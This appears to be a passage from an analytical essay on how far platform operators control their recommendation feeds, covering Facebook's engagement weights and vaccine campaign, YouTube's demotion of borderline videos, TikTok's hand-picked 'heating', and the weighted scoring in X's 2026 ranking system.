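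As an invented example, suppose the system multiplies the chance of each response by its points and adds the results. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of getting a like from a user and a 1% chance of getting a comment, so it scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.50. A post about a political quarrel has a 5% chance of a like, a 2% chance of an angry reaction and a 4% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.35. The quarrel ranks higher, although the user is only about half as likely to respond to it. The real score drew on more than 10,000 signals, but a heavy weight on comments would still favor posts likely to draw them.

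### What the new objective produced

The change improved much of what Facebook measured. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. The company therefore had some positive control over the quantity of interaction, but not necessarily over whether it was meaningful in the ordinary sense, because a long insult earned as many points as a long letter of thanks. When data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

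Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn. One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled to find readers. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase negative posts from half of its output to 80%. Both had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and the party may have preferred to blame an algorithm for its own negative posts. But Facebook's own researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured.

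The angry emoji later attracted most of the publicity. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. Merrill and Oremus's figures support this objection. In a typical week users clicked "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points per reaction, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. They could still matter a great deal for the few posts that received most of them, but the weight on comments and reshares was probably more important overall.

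### Corrections made and refused

In July 2019 employees began circulating a proposal to reduce the value of several reactions, including "angry", to that of a like or to zero. One of them called it an easy fix compared with trying to identify toxic comments. Facebook dropped the worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out" because managers did not want to value some emotions more than others. In 2020 Facebook cut the value of all the reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero.

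The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity did not change. The published account gives no indication that engineers had been unable to set the same weight to zero in 2019.

Concern about losing engagement played a clearer part in a different refusal. The 2018 formula gave extra weight to posts that were predicted to keep drawing comments and shares as they passed from user to user. In spring 2020, data scientists reduced this weight for political and health posts after early tests showed that doing so limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021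 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement measures now outweighed the benefits.

Facebook also had less negative control than its employees had assumed over the posts its algorithm ranked highest, and its managers had not chosen this limit. The standard way to demote a post was to halve its score. In the invented example, halving the quarrel's 1.35 leaves 0.675, still above the holiday photo's 0.50. Real scores were far more uneven. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that the system set no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. Halving a score of a billion still leaves the post at the top of the feed. The boosts Facebook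 had built into its formula were one cause of the problem.

The corrections show that Facebook could reduce some of the harm that came with its new objective, but not that it could have produced the warm conversations Zuckerberg described. None of the tests in the published documents was designed to produce them directly. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said that the platform had grown so complex that Facebook didn't understand how the change might backfire.

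### Later research on the 2018 change

Two studies examined the same period without relying on the leaked documents. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, asked 1,115 American users which public pages and groups they followed, then collected 193 million posts from a sample of those sources. They used earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without the 2018 change. Compared with that estimate, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth, while the number of political posts barely changed. These increases are relative, so a share of 18%, the average over the whole period, would rise to about 21% in the first year.

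Zaman and colleagues conclude that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts with little engagement. But they counted everything the pages and groups published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone, and a ranking change can't by itself remove a post from that count. Their figures fit better with publishers writing fewer non-political posts, perhaps because those posts no longer reached many people. If so, Facebook's objective changed the candidate pool as well as the order of the feed. The method can't separate the effect of the ranking change from the effects of elections and other events in those years. Zaman and colleagues treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate of its size.

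Zaman and colleagues used the same method and found almost no effect from Facebook's attempt in February 2021 to show less politics. Pages published about 0.5% fewer political posts, and their share of all posts did not change. This is a poor test of negative control, because pages could keep publishing posts that Facebook had stopped showing. The researchers also cite two studies in which changes to the algorithm between 2021 and 2024 made news less visible.

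The effect of the weights themselves remains uncertain. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) compared engagement patterns against the history of the ranking algorithm and concluded that they needed more detailed information to determine the weights' role.

### Promoting vaccines

On 15 March 2021 Zuckerberg announced a campaign to help bring 50 million people "a step closer" to Covid-19 vaccines (Facebook 2021). This is looser than a promise to get 50 million people vaccinated, since even looking up a clinic's opening hours is arguably a step.

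Several of the campaign's tools did not depend on the ranking algorithm. Facebook put an information centre with an appointment finder directly into the feed, gave health ministries free advertising, and added labels with World Health Organization safety information to posts about vaccines. In the terms of the program monitors that Ligatti and colleagues studied, these were insertions, and they gave Facebook substantial positive control over what appeared on the screen. The company also used negative control. In February it had expanded the list of false vaccine claims it would delete, and by the announcement it had removed another two million items.

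The comments caused more trouble. *How Facebook's Algorithm Thwarted Its CEO's Desire To Promote Covid Vaccination* (Low, 2021) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Sam Schechner and colleagues, who obtained a memo from the weeks before the announcement. In the memo, researchers estimated that about 41% of comments on English-language vaccine posts risked discouraging vaccination. Users saw comments on vaccine posts 775 million times a day.

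Other internal estimates were higher. One researcher read only 110 comments, drawn from those across the site that mentioned Covid-19 and vaccines, and classed about two thirds as opposed to vaccines. The Associated Press found an estimate of up to 60% for comments on vaccine posts, but this included comments that were merely reluctant. Aaron Simpson, a Facebook spokesman, called the research preliminary and said that it overstated the amount of misleading content. A comment can also discourage vaccination without being false, such as by describing a real side effect. Still, hostile comments were common by all of these estimates.

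When Facebook moved a post from Unicef, the United Nations children's agency, up the feed, the comment thread moved with it, and the additional readers could add comments. The 2018 weights probably strengthened the effect, because attacks on the vaccine and replies defending it both counted as interaction, which helped carry the post to more people. A Unicef employee told Schechner and colleagues that the agency's vaccine posts drew a great many hostile comments when they reached a wider audience than usual, for example because they featured a famous spokesperson. Facebook could show people the official post but couldn't ensure that they saw it without a rebuttal underneath.

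Accounts conflict on how health agencies reacted. The Associated Press, relying on the documents, reported that Unicef and the World Health Organization refused to use advertising that Facebook had given them. Unicef told the *Journal* that it kept using its advertising credits because its surveys showed that the campaigns increased confidence in vaccines.

### The test on 6,000 users

In early 2021 Facebook researchers changed how the feed ranked vaccine posts for more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. The feed normally favoured posts that attracted the most engagement, but for these users it selected vaccine posts by trustworthiness. The users saw nearly 12% less content with claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and 8% more content from authoritative health organisations. Their negative interactions on the site fell by 7%.

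This result counts against the asymmetry claim, as far as outputs are concerned. Facebook wanted more posts from health authorities and got them by changing the ranking. The same change also served negative control, and its positive and negative effects were roughly equal in size. An earlier attempt to limit health misinformation through ranking had reduced views by 6.7% to 9.9%, according to a June 2020 memo that Schechner and colleagues obtained. Facebook does not seem to have been much better at suppressing posts through ranking than at promoting them.

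The extra official posts may have merely filled the gaps left by the debunked ones. That depends on how common each type was, and the news reports don't include those figures. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 vaccine posts in the feed had contained debunked claims and 200 had come from health authorities. The test would then have removed 6 debunked posts and added 16 official ones, so at least 10 of the additions must have displaced something else. If there had instead been 200 debunked posts and 50 official ones, the test would have removed 24 and added 4, so all the additions could have fit in the gaps.

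The effects were also modest. An 8% increase takes a user from 25 official posts to 27, and this is an average across thousands of people, so the effect on any one of them could differ. The news reports give neither margins of error nor the length of the test. Independent researchers have since run their own feed experiments, but Facebook's test is valuable because the system's operator ran it and could have put the new ranking into general use.

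It says little about vaccinations, because none of the reported results concerns whether anyone made an appointment.

### What Facebook could not do and what it declined

Facebook could not reliably find the comments it objected to, because its systems for detecting vaccine misinformation had been built for posts. Two data scientists improvised a method for comments in February 2021, and one of them described the company's ability to detect vaccine-hesitant comments as bad in English and almost non-existent in other languages. The systems also made mistakes on posts. One post that called vaccines experimental reached three million views without being demoted because the software misclassified it as Romanian. Facebook therefore lacked precise negative control over comments at the start of its campaign. Its earlier choices had contributed to this, since its own research in 2018 and 2019 had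 identified comments as an important source of misinformation.

The company could, however, have closed comments on vaccine posts entirely. An employee proposed this as a stopgap until detection improved, and a colleague wrote on 2 March that the idea was very interesting, but the company did not act on it. This coarse control would have silenced honest questions and supportive replies along with the attacks, but it would not have required anyone to tell them apart.

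Facebook took smaller steps over the following months. In late March it let users turn off comments on their own public posts. By early April it had cut the number of comments a person could make on posts from health authorities from 300 an hour to 13, which still allowed more than 100 in an eight-hour day. In May it began halving the ranking scores of vaccine posts that were sensationalist or discouraging, after a manual review. The cap made sense because a relatively small group wrote much of the material. In the communities that most distrusted vaccines, Facebook's researchers attributed half of all views of anti-vaccine content to 111 accounts.

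Facebook also delayed the new ranking. It implemented many of the test's findings in April, about a month after employees had urged a quick launch, and shelved others. Its representatives said it had needed time to consider and carry out the changes. A month is not long for a change to a feed with billions of users, but this delay mattered because only a tenth of Americans had received a first dose.

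The Associated Press quotes critics who say that Facebook hesitated to close comments because they bring in advertising money. The story cites no internal record of that motive, whereas there is one of Zuckerberg's condition in 2020 that a change must not reduce MSI. Zuckerberg had also given a reason of principle. In September 2020 he said it would be difficult to stop people from describing harm they attributed to a vaccine, and in March 2021 he told a House hearing that Facebook should be careful about restricting what people say about their "lived experiences", as PolitiFact reported. He later complained that the company had done too much. *How Zuckerberg censored Covid on Facebook* (Attenborough, 2024) describes a letter to a congressional committee in which he wrote that White House officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook and that it had made choices it would not repeat.

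Zuckerberg's objection to censorship and his concern for engagement both make Facebook unwilling, rather than unable, to act. A company that fears losing engagement may act once it learns that a change doesn't reduce engagement, as happened with the angry emoji, but one that regards a comment as legitimate speech may leave the comment up even when it has a perfect classifier.

### Facebook's reply and the evidence on outcomes

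Simpson told Schechner and colleagues that Facebook was "focused on outcomes", and that vaccine hesitancy among its American users had fallen by about 50% since January. In July, Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, argued that 85% of its American users had been vaccinated or wanted to be, while President Biden had missed his goal of vaccinating 70% of Americans. Mother Jones' *Facebook’s Own Research Confirms It Is a Hotbed of Vaccine Denial* quotes his conclusion that Facebook was not the reason Biden missed the goal. Rosen's 85% included people who wanted to be vaccinated but had not been, while Biden's goal counted only people who had been vaccinated.

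These figures also do not show that the campaign worked, because vaccines were becoming easier to get and more familiar throughout those months, and Facebook offered no comparison with similar people who had not seen the campaign. Critics who blame Facebook for low vaccination rates also lack such a comparison.

Later research suggests that even deleting posts had mixed results. According to Tech Policy Press, researchers who studied Facebook's removal policy found that the share of links to low-credibility sources rose in anti-vaccine pages and groups, while the share of links to high-credibility sources fell in pro-vaccine pages. They suggested that removing some false posts may have drawn more attention to websites that routinely published misinformation.

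### When demotion stopped working

In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods should have been losing distribution, but their views were rising by as much as 30% worldwide. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), citing an internal report, says the engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. During the same period, the system also failed to properly demote some probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years.

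Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed that demotion had been inconsistent on five occasions. In a statement carried by The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), he said The Verge's report "vastly overstated" the fault, because most posts are not eligible for demotion and the fault had affected only a very small number of views. According to the internal report, up to half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk. These statements can both be true, since a view may be exposed to a fault without containing anything harmful. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, pointed out that Osborne gave no data to support his claim, and that The Verge's article didn't say how many posts had benefited.

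Facebook had chosen to demote these posts, and for about five months its engineers tried to restore the demotions but could not do so reliably, so unwillingness explains little of the failure. The loss of negative control was real but limited, because Facebook could still delete content that broke its rules outright. Demotion has been more dependable elsewhere, notably at YouTube, but Facebook's engineers needed a way to notice when it stopped working, and for two years the fault produced no sign they could detect.

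## Demotion at YouTube and hand-picked promotion at TikTok

In January 2019, after nearly two years of criticism for recommending conspiracy theories, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer of them without taking them down. TikTok staff used an internal tool to guarantee an audience for videos they favoured. Unlike Facebook's broken demotions, both interventions largely changed the feeds as the operators intended, so they are useful for comparing the suppression of an output with its production.

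### How YouTube finds "borderline" videos

YouTube wanted to limit content that came close to breaking its rules or that could misinform people in harmful ways. In its announcement, it gave three examples: fake miracle cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat, and blatantly false accounts of the September 11 attacks. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the site's content. People could still find the videos by searching, and a channel's subscribers could still get them as recommendations.

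People upload more videos to YouTube than any staff could watch, so the company has outside evaluators judge a sample. The evaluators consider whether a video is inaccurate or deceptive, whether it is intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, a progress report from December 2019, each video gets up to nine opinions, and medical doctors advise on claims about treatments. YouTube combines the answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline. Engineers then train a classifier to predict that score for videos no evaluator has seen. YouTube later explained that it ranks any video the classifier labels borderline lower in its recommendations.

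The penalty can take several forms, which Gillespie (2022) studied in *Do Not Recommend?*, an essay that draws on company documents and background conversations with platform employees. An operator can leave a video out of the candidate pool or only lower its score, in which case it may still rank at the top for someone whose viewing history it closely matches. Either penalty can apply to only some users, for example by age or region.

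### How much the recommendations changed

By December 2019 YouTube had made more than 30 changes to reduce these recommendations. It reported an average drop of 70% in the time that viewers in the United States spent on borderline videos it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with January.

Total viewing of borderline videos must have fallen by less, unless viewing from other sources fell just as steeply. Suppose, for example, that Americans had spent 100 hours on such videos, 40 of them after recommendations of this kind. A 70% fall would reduce the 40 hours to 12 and the total to 72, a drop of 28%. YouTube later acknowledged that borderline content got most of its views from other sources. Subscriptions are one such source. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), a study of election misinformation,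 cites an earlier audit in which users with high racial resentment saw more extremist content, typically because they subscribed to extremist channels.

Outsiders also can't check the 70% directly, because YouTube's own methods determine which videos count as borderline. If the classifier never flags some type of conspiracy video, that type is missing from both the January and the autumn totals.

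In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) built a separate classifier. Chaslot had worked on YouTube's recommender and had publicly criticised it. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, the researchers took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube proposed to play next. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, and their classifier used titles, descriptions, transcripts and comments to estimate which were conspiratorial. They analysed more than eight million recommendations in total.

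The conspiratorial share peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and fell by about 70%, to a brief low of 3%, in early June 2019. Faddoul and colleagues judged this trend mostly consistent with YouTube's claims. Because recommendations beside popular videos reach more people, they also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it accompanied. The weighted share rose again after May 2019, and by the end of the study conspiratorial recommendations were only 40% less common than when YouTube announced its policy.

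The audit's 40% figure measures recommendations, whereas YouTube's 70% figure measures time spent watching. The researchers also collected their data without cookies, so YouTube could not personalise the recommendations. With personalisation, people who already watched conspiracy videos may have seen a smaller change.

The conspiratorial share had peaked just before the announcement, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But ten channels supplied more than 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. The public is unlikely to have lost interest in all ten at once, so a decline that was already under way probably doesn't explain most of the fall. YouTube evidently had strong negative control over the channels it chose to demote.

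Meanwhile, the share of conspiratorial recommendations going to five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. This increase was too large to result only from a fall in the total number of conspiratorial recommendations. Even if that total had fallen by 70%, the five channels would have gone from less than 0.5 to 7.5 recommendations for every 100 in the original total. Most of these channels mixed conspiratorial videos with ordinary ones, and Faddoul and colleagues suspected that YouTube had exempted them from demotion.

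Effects outside YouTube were mixed too. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that people on Twitter and Reddit shared fewer of the conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending. But on Reddit, sharing of videos from a larger set of conspiracy-oriented channels increased.

### Whether YouTube could have done more

Faddoul and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the rebound. Video makers might have worked out how to avoid demotion, YouTube might have begun to automate work that people had done, or it might have relaxed its criteria because users were unhappy or less engaged. The first two would be limits on YouTube's ability, while the third would be a choice.

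The audit found few recommendations of conspiracy videos about the three subjects in YouTube's announcement, and none about the new coronavirus, although many such videos were on the site. The auditors concluded that what to demote was "a question of policy more than technology". This is persuasive for subjects that YouTube watched closely, but less so for the rest, because success on a few prominent subjects doesn't establish that the company could have been as precise with every conspiracy theory at once.

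YouTube may have given up little by demoting these videos. YouTube says total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style content. Many advertisers also refused to appear beside borderline videos. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2018, writing about Facebook, that people engage more with posts that come close to the limit of what a platform allows, wherever that limit is set. If YouTube is right about its own site, the 2019 policy reveals little about whether the company would suppress something that made it money.

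### What the classifier's errors do

YouTube's published explanations don't include its error rates, but the audit's classifier gives an idea of the problem. On 340 test videos, it found 86% of those that a person had labelled conspiratorial, and 78% of the videos it flagged had that label. At those rates, it would catch 86 of every 100 conspiracy videos, miss 14 and wrongly flag about 24 others. Some of the videos it wrongly flagged debunked conspiracy theories, using much of the same vocabulary. The proportions would be different across the whole of YouTube, because the researchers chose test videos evenly from the full range of scores, and YouTube has far more data to train a classifier on.

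A video stays in the recommendations if the classifier misses it. Wrongly demoting a video does less damage than wrongly deleting it, because the video stays online, but the mistake is harder to discover. Makers can see that a video has been deleted and complain, whereas a demoted video just gets fewer views, which could also be due to a dull title or a busy news day. Gillespie points out that there is no "normal" reach to compare against.

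The loss can also compound, because the audience a video finds today affects whom the system shows it to tomorrow. Suppose every 10 viewers lead the recommender to show a video to 9 more. An initial 1,000 viewers then grow to 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000. If demotion halves the follow-on audience at each step, from 9 to 4.5, the total falls to 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 1,800, a loss of 82%.

Gillespie calls all such techniques "reduction" and argues that they are a form of content moderation, like deletion. Companies tend to separate moderation from recommendation. Trust and safety teams enforce rules against harmful material, while recommendation teams look for what users will find most appealing. YouTube presented its borderline policy as an improvement to recommendations, in a post that also discussed misleading headlines and users who had seen too many cookie videos. But the policy's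 purpose was to limit harmful speech, and Gillespie wants the public to scrutinise it as moderation. When he wrote, the platforms' transparency reports covered removals but not reductions.

The omission matters because reduction can affect far more material than removal. Gillespie's shorter essay, *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning* (2022), quotes Facebook's July 2021 statement that it had removed over 18 million pieces of Covid-19 misinformation and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million. Gillespie suggests that a company might prefer reduction because it avoids some accusations of censorship, lets the company respond to a fast-changing subject before it has written a precise rule, and lets it keep earning money from people who seek the material out. YouTube's own explanation is that misinformation changes quickly and often lacks the clear consensus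 that exists about terrorism or child safety.

### Heating at TikTok

TikTok had described its For You feed, the app's main stream of recommended videos, as the work of an algorithm. In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed that staff could also choose some of the feed's videos by hand. According to Search Engine Land's *TikTok has a secret “Heating” (cheating?) button*, Forbes drew on internal documents and six current or former employees of TikTok or its parent company, ByteDance.

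Employees called the practice "heating". An employee chose a video and set a target number of views, and the system showed the video to people until it reached that target, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. Heated videos appeared as ordinary recommendations, with no advertising label. According to the internal documents, heated videos made up about 1% to 2% of the videos that people saw each day.

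TikTok confirmed that some of its employees in the United States could use the tool, and a spokesperson, Jamie Favazza, said that it gave users more varied content. *The Secret “Heating” Button* (Fernandez, 2023), a marketing blog's summary, reports this reply and a much lower company figure of 0.002% of videos. If TikTok's figure is a share of videos and the documents' figure is a share of views, both could be right. A heated video would then have had 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one. The two figures may also cover different countries or periods.

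Employees used heating for more than variety. TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* repeats Forbes's finding that staff used it to court influencers and brands, who became more interested in working with TikTok when their view counts rose. This may have disadvantaged people with whom TikTok wanted no such relationship. Some employees also heated their own accounts or their spouses', against the company's rules. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok used heating "would be a first step".

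The system was built for "always", in that an employee with access to the tool could produce a wanted output with very little effort. The self-promotion was a failure of "never", because evidently nothing reliably stopped the same employee from producing an unauthorised one. Requiring a second person's approval would have made misuse harder but added some delay, as an additional lock does on a warhead.

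Heating gave TikTok very strong positive control over outputs. The target was a number of views, so the system could keep promoting a video until it reached that number. TikTok could ensure that a video got 100,000 views, but not that viewers liked it or followed its maker, or that a brand flattered by the views signed a contract. The published accounts don't include figures on how often these outcomes followed.

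### One video or a whole category

Operators can suppress or promote either a whole category or a single item. YouTube demotes categories and TikTok promotes individual videos, but each company chose that scale. YouTube can also delete a single video, which needs no classifier once someone has found it, and it promotes categories as well.

The evaluators who identify borderline videos also judge how authoritative videos are. They consider the expertise a video needs and the reputations of the speaker and the channel. A second classifier extends these judgements to other videos, and for news and information YouTube gives more promotion to videos with higher scores. In December 2019 YouTube reported that for searches such as "Brexit", an average of 93% of the videos in the top ten results came from high-authority channels. The company decided which channels had high authority and gave no earlier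 figure for comparison, so the size of the change is unknown. Well-known broadcasters had also made many videos about Brexit, so YouTube had plenty to promote.

A platform therefore needs a classifier to promote or demote a category. Heating doesn't need one because a person has already recognised the video, but for the same reason it can't easily be extended to a category. To fill a quarter of the feed with good local reporting, TikTok would need either enough staff to find the videos in every town or software to find them, and the software would make the same two kinds of mistake as YouTube's classifier.

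### Both practices since 2025

YouTube still describes its approach in much the same terms. Google's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation, covers the second half of 2025. It lists, among YouTube's methods, raising high-quality information in recommendations and curbing the spread of harmful misinformation. Google reused this wording from its previous report because it had nothing new to share. The passage contains no figure for the effect of demotion.

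YouTube has also applied reduction to other material. Digiday's *The Rundown* reports that its chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised in January 2026 to "reduce the spread of low quality AI content". At the start of October, YouTube announced that recommendations on Shorts, its feed of brief vertical videos, would no longer favour clips copied from others. Romero (2026), in *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*, describes this as a push for originality. According to Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, YouTube gave no start date, no recovery period for affected channels, and no screen where owners could check their channel's status. Anyone the new classifier wrongly flags therefore still faces the lack of visible traces that Gillespie described in 2022.

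An outside test suggests that YouTube has become better at suppressing one type of harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up simulated accounts of 13-year-old girls in the United States, Britain and the European Union. According to a summary by MLex (2026), harmful recommendations about eating disorders fell from one in three in 2024 to one in nine in 2026. The group also found that panels offering help in a crisis did not appear consistently where users most needed them. These results appear to show better negative control and unreliable positive control, but the test can't establish why the panels were inconsistent. Inserting a panel depends on recognising the subject, as demotion does, so YouTube's software may have failed to recognise it, or its staff may have set the panels to appear too rarely.

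The accounts of heating describe TikTok in early 2023, so they can't establish whether the company or its US business still does it. Google has since publicly opposed one form of compulsory promotion. Lawmakers in the EU and Britain have discussed "prominence" rules, which could make YouTube favour organisations that a government has selected. In *The future of discovery*, Google objects that videos succeed on YouTube because they connect with an audience, "not because a gatekeeper chose them", and that the rules would push other creators back. Google considers this unfair to those creators, but concedes that YouTube could carry the rules out.

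## X's ranking system before and after January 2026

YouTube and TikTok gained control over their feeds by adding tools to a recommender. X, formerly Twitter, did roughly the opposite in January 2026, when it published a new version of the system behind its For You feed and announced that it had removed the features its engineers had built by hand. X had published parts of the older system in 2023, so outsiders can compare the two and look for controls that disappeared.

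### The code Twitter published in 2023

Elon Musk released some of Twitter's ranking code on 31 March 2023, five months after buying the company. Much of the system depended on hand-built features, which are properties that engineers choose to measure and give to a ranking model, such as whether a post contains a picture or how often two people reply to each other. In the newsletter post *X just open sourced its algorithm*, helloai recalled that Twitter had hundreds of these features and compared the system to a city built in layers by different teams over a decade.

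Before January 2026, trained models already did part of the ranking. According to Twitter's public repository, *the algorithm*, the notification system used a "light ranker" to cut down a huge pool of posts, then a "heavy ranker" to predict the probability that a user would open each notification and engage with it. The feed's ranking formula multiplied the predicted probability of each response by a weight. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists some of the weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click through to a profile and 13.5 for a reply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", also had a high weight. Twitter had already changed the weights file once by the time the institute wrote.

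Other parts of the code were plain rules. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), a blogger's round-up of reactions, quotes a reader of the code who found that a picture or video doubled a post's score and that a link to another website generally got the post marked as spam unless the post had enough engagement. The reader also reported that a like multiplied the score by 30 and a reply by only 1, almost the reverse of the weights in Landian News. Both sets of numbers may be genuine, since a system with several ranking stages can score the same post in different ways.

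Journalists had reported in February 2023 that Twitter was boosting Musk's own posts. The code released the next month contained a label called "author_is_elon", next to labels for Republican and Democratic authors. A label doesn't raise a score by itself, and engineers can also use one to measure how a change affects a group, so the labels alone don't establish special treatment, though the reader in the round-up took them as signs of it. The "author_is_elon" label does show that boosting one person would have been easy, because once software can recognise an author, a single added line can multiply that author's scores by any number the operator chooses. Such a line would give the operator positive control over one person's reach, much as heating gave TikTok positive control over the reach of one video.

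Nobody outside the company could test this properly. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, saw no sign that the published code was inauthentic but described it as highly redacted and incomplete. Critics quoted by Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*, complained that the code was released without the data needed to understand it. The old system may have been easier for Twitter's engineers to adjust than the new one is, but it was never transparent to the public.

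### How the new system builds a feed

According to the repository's documentation, the system that X published on 20 January 2026 assembles a feed in stages. The first stage, retrieval, uses two components to build a pool of candidate posts. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix finds posts from other accounts. Phoenix represents the user and each post as a list of numbers and fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

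Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. The remaining posts go to a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots. X adapted the transformer's code from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. The transformer uses the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions to estimate the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions on a post, including liking it, replying to it, looking at it for a while, blocking its author and reporting it.

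X combines these estimates in a weighted sum:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and selects the posts with the highest scores. A final filter removes posts that are deleted, spam or violent.

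X announced that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Some heuristics, or rules of thumb, remain, including the penalty for repeated authors and the age limit on posts, although a comment on the release that SoylentNews reproduced claimed that there were "no manual heuristics". The weighted sum also survived from the old system. The main change was in how the system makes predictions. Engineers used to decide which properties of a post might be relevant, whereas the transformer learns relevance from what users did before. X's stated reason for this change was that it made the company's data systems much simpler.

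### What changing a weight can do

The weights show how much control remains after the model has made its predictions. Suppose X counted only three actions, with invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(block) | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

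Post A's first score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 − 0.001 × 50 = 0.15. Post B's is 0.05 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 − 0.002 × 50 = 0.25. B ranks higher because people are three times as likely to reply to it. The posts tie at a reply weight of 5, so if X cuts the weight from 10 to 4, A ranks higher.

An operator can reverse the order of two posts by changing a weight, without retraining the model. But the same change also reverses every other pair of posts that differ in the same way. Lowering the reply weight to demote a quarrel will also demote a request for advice if the model predicts the same number of replies to both.

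Some results are out of reach whatever the weights. Suppose two posts describe the same flood, one accurately and one falsely, and the model predicts identical actions for both. Their difference in score is

Σ weightᵢ × (P(actionᵢ on the accurate post) − P(actionᵢ on the false post))

Every bracket is zero, so the difference is zero for any choice of weights. Real posts rarely match this exactly. If users reported false posts more often than true ones, a heavier penalty on reports would help accuracy a little, but it would also lower the ranking of true posts that people report because they dislike them. To favour accuracy directly, X would have to add a term for it, which would require a classifier that can estimate whether a post is true.

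Even when posts have different predictions, changing the weights can't always produce a wanted order. Suppose post C's predicted probabilities are all halfway between those of A and B (0.075, 0.02 and 0.0015). Its score will always be halfway between theirs, which is 0.20 with the original weights, so no set of weights can put C above both. An operator that wants C at the top must use a method other than changing the weights.

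The weights also can't arrange a feed as a whole. X designed the transformer so that a post's score doesn't depend on the other candidates. This makes scores easier to store and reuse, but it means that neither the model nor the weighted sum can guarantee "one local news item among the first five posts". Only a step that operates on the whole list can do that, such as the one that lowers the scores of posts by repeated authors.

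### What X added after January

When Musk promised the January release, he also committed X to monthly updates with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The updates since then have mostly added controls.

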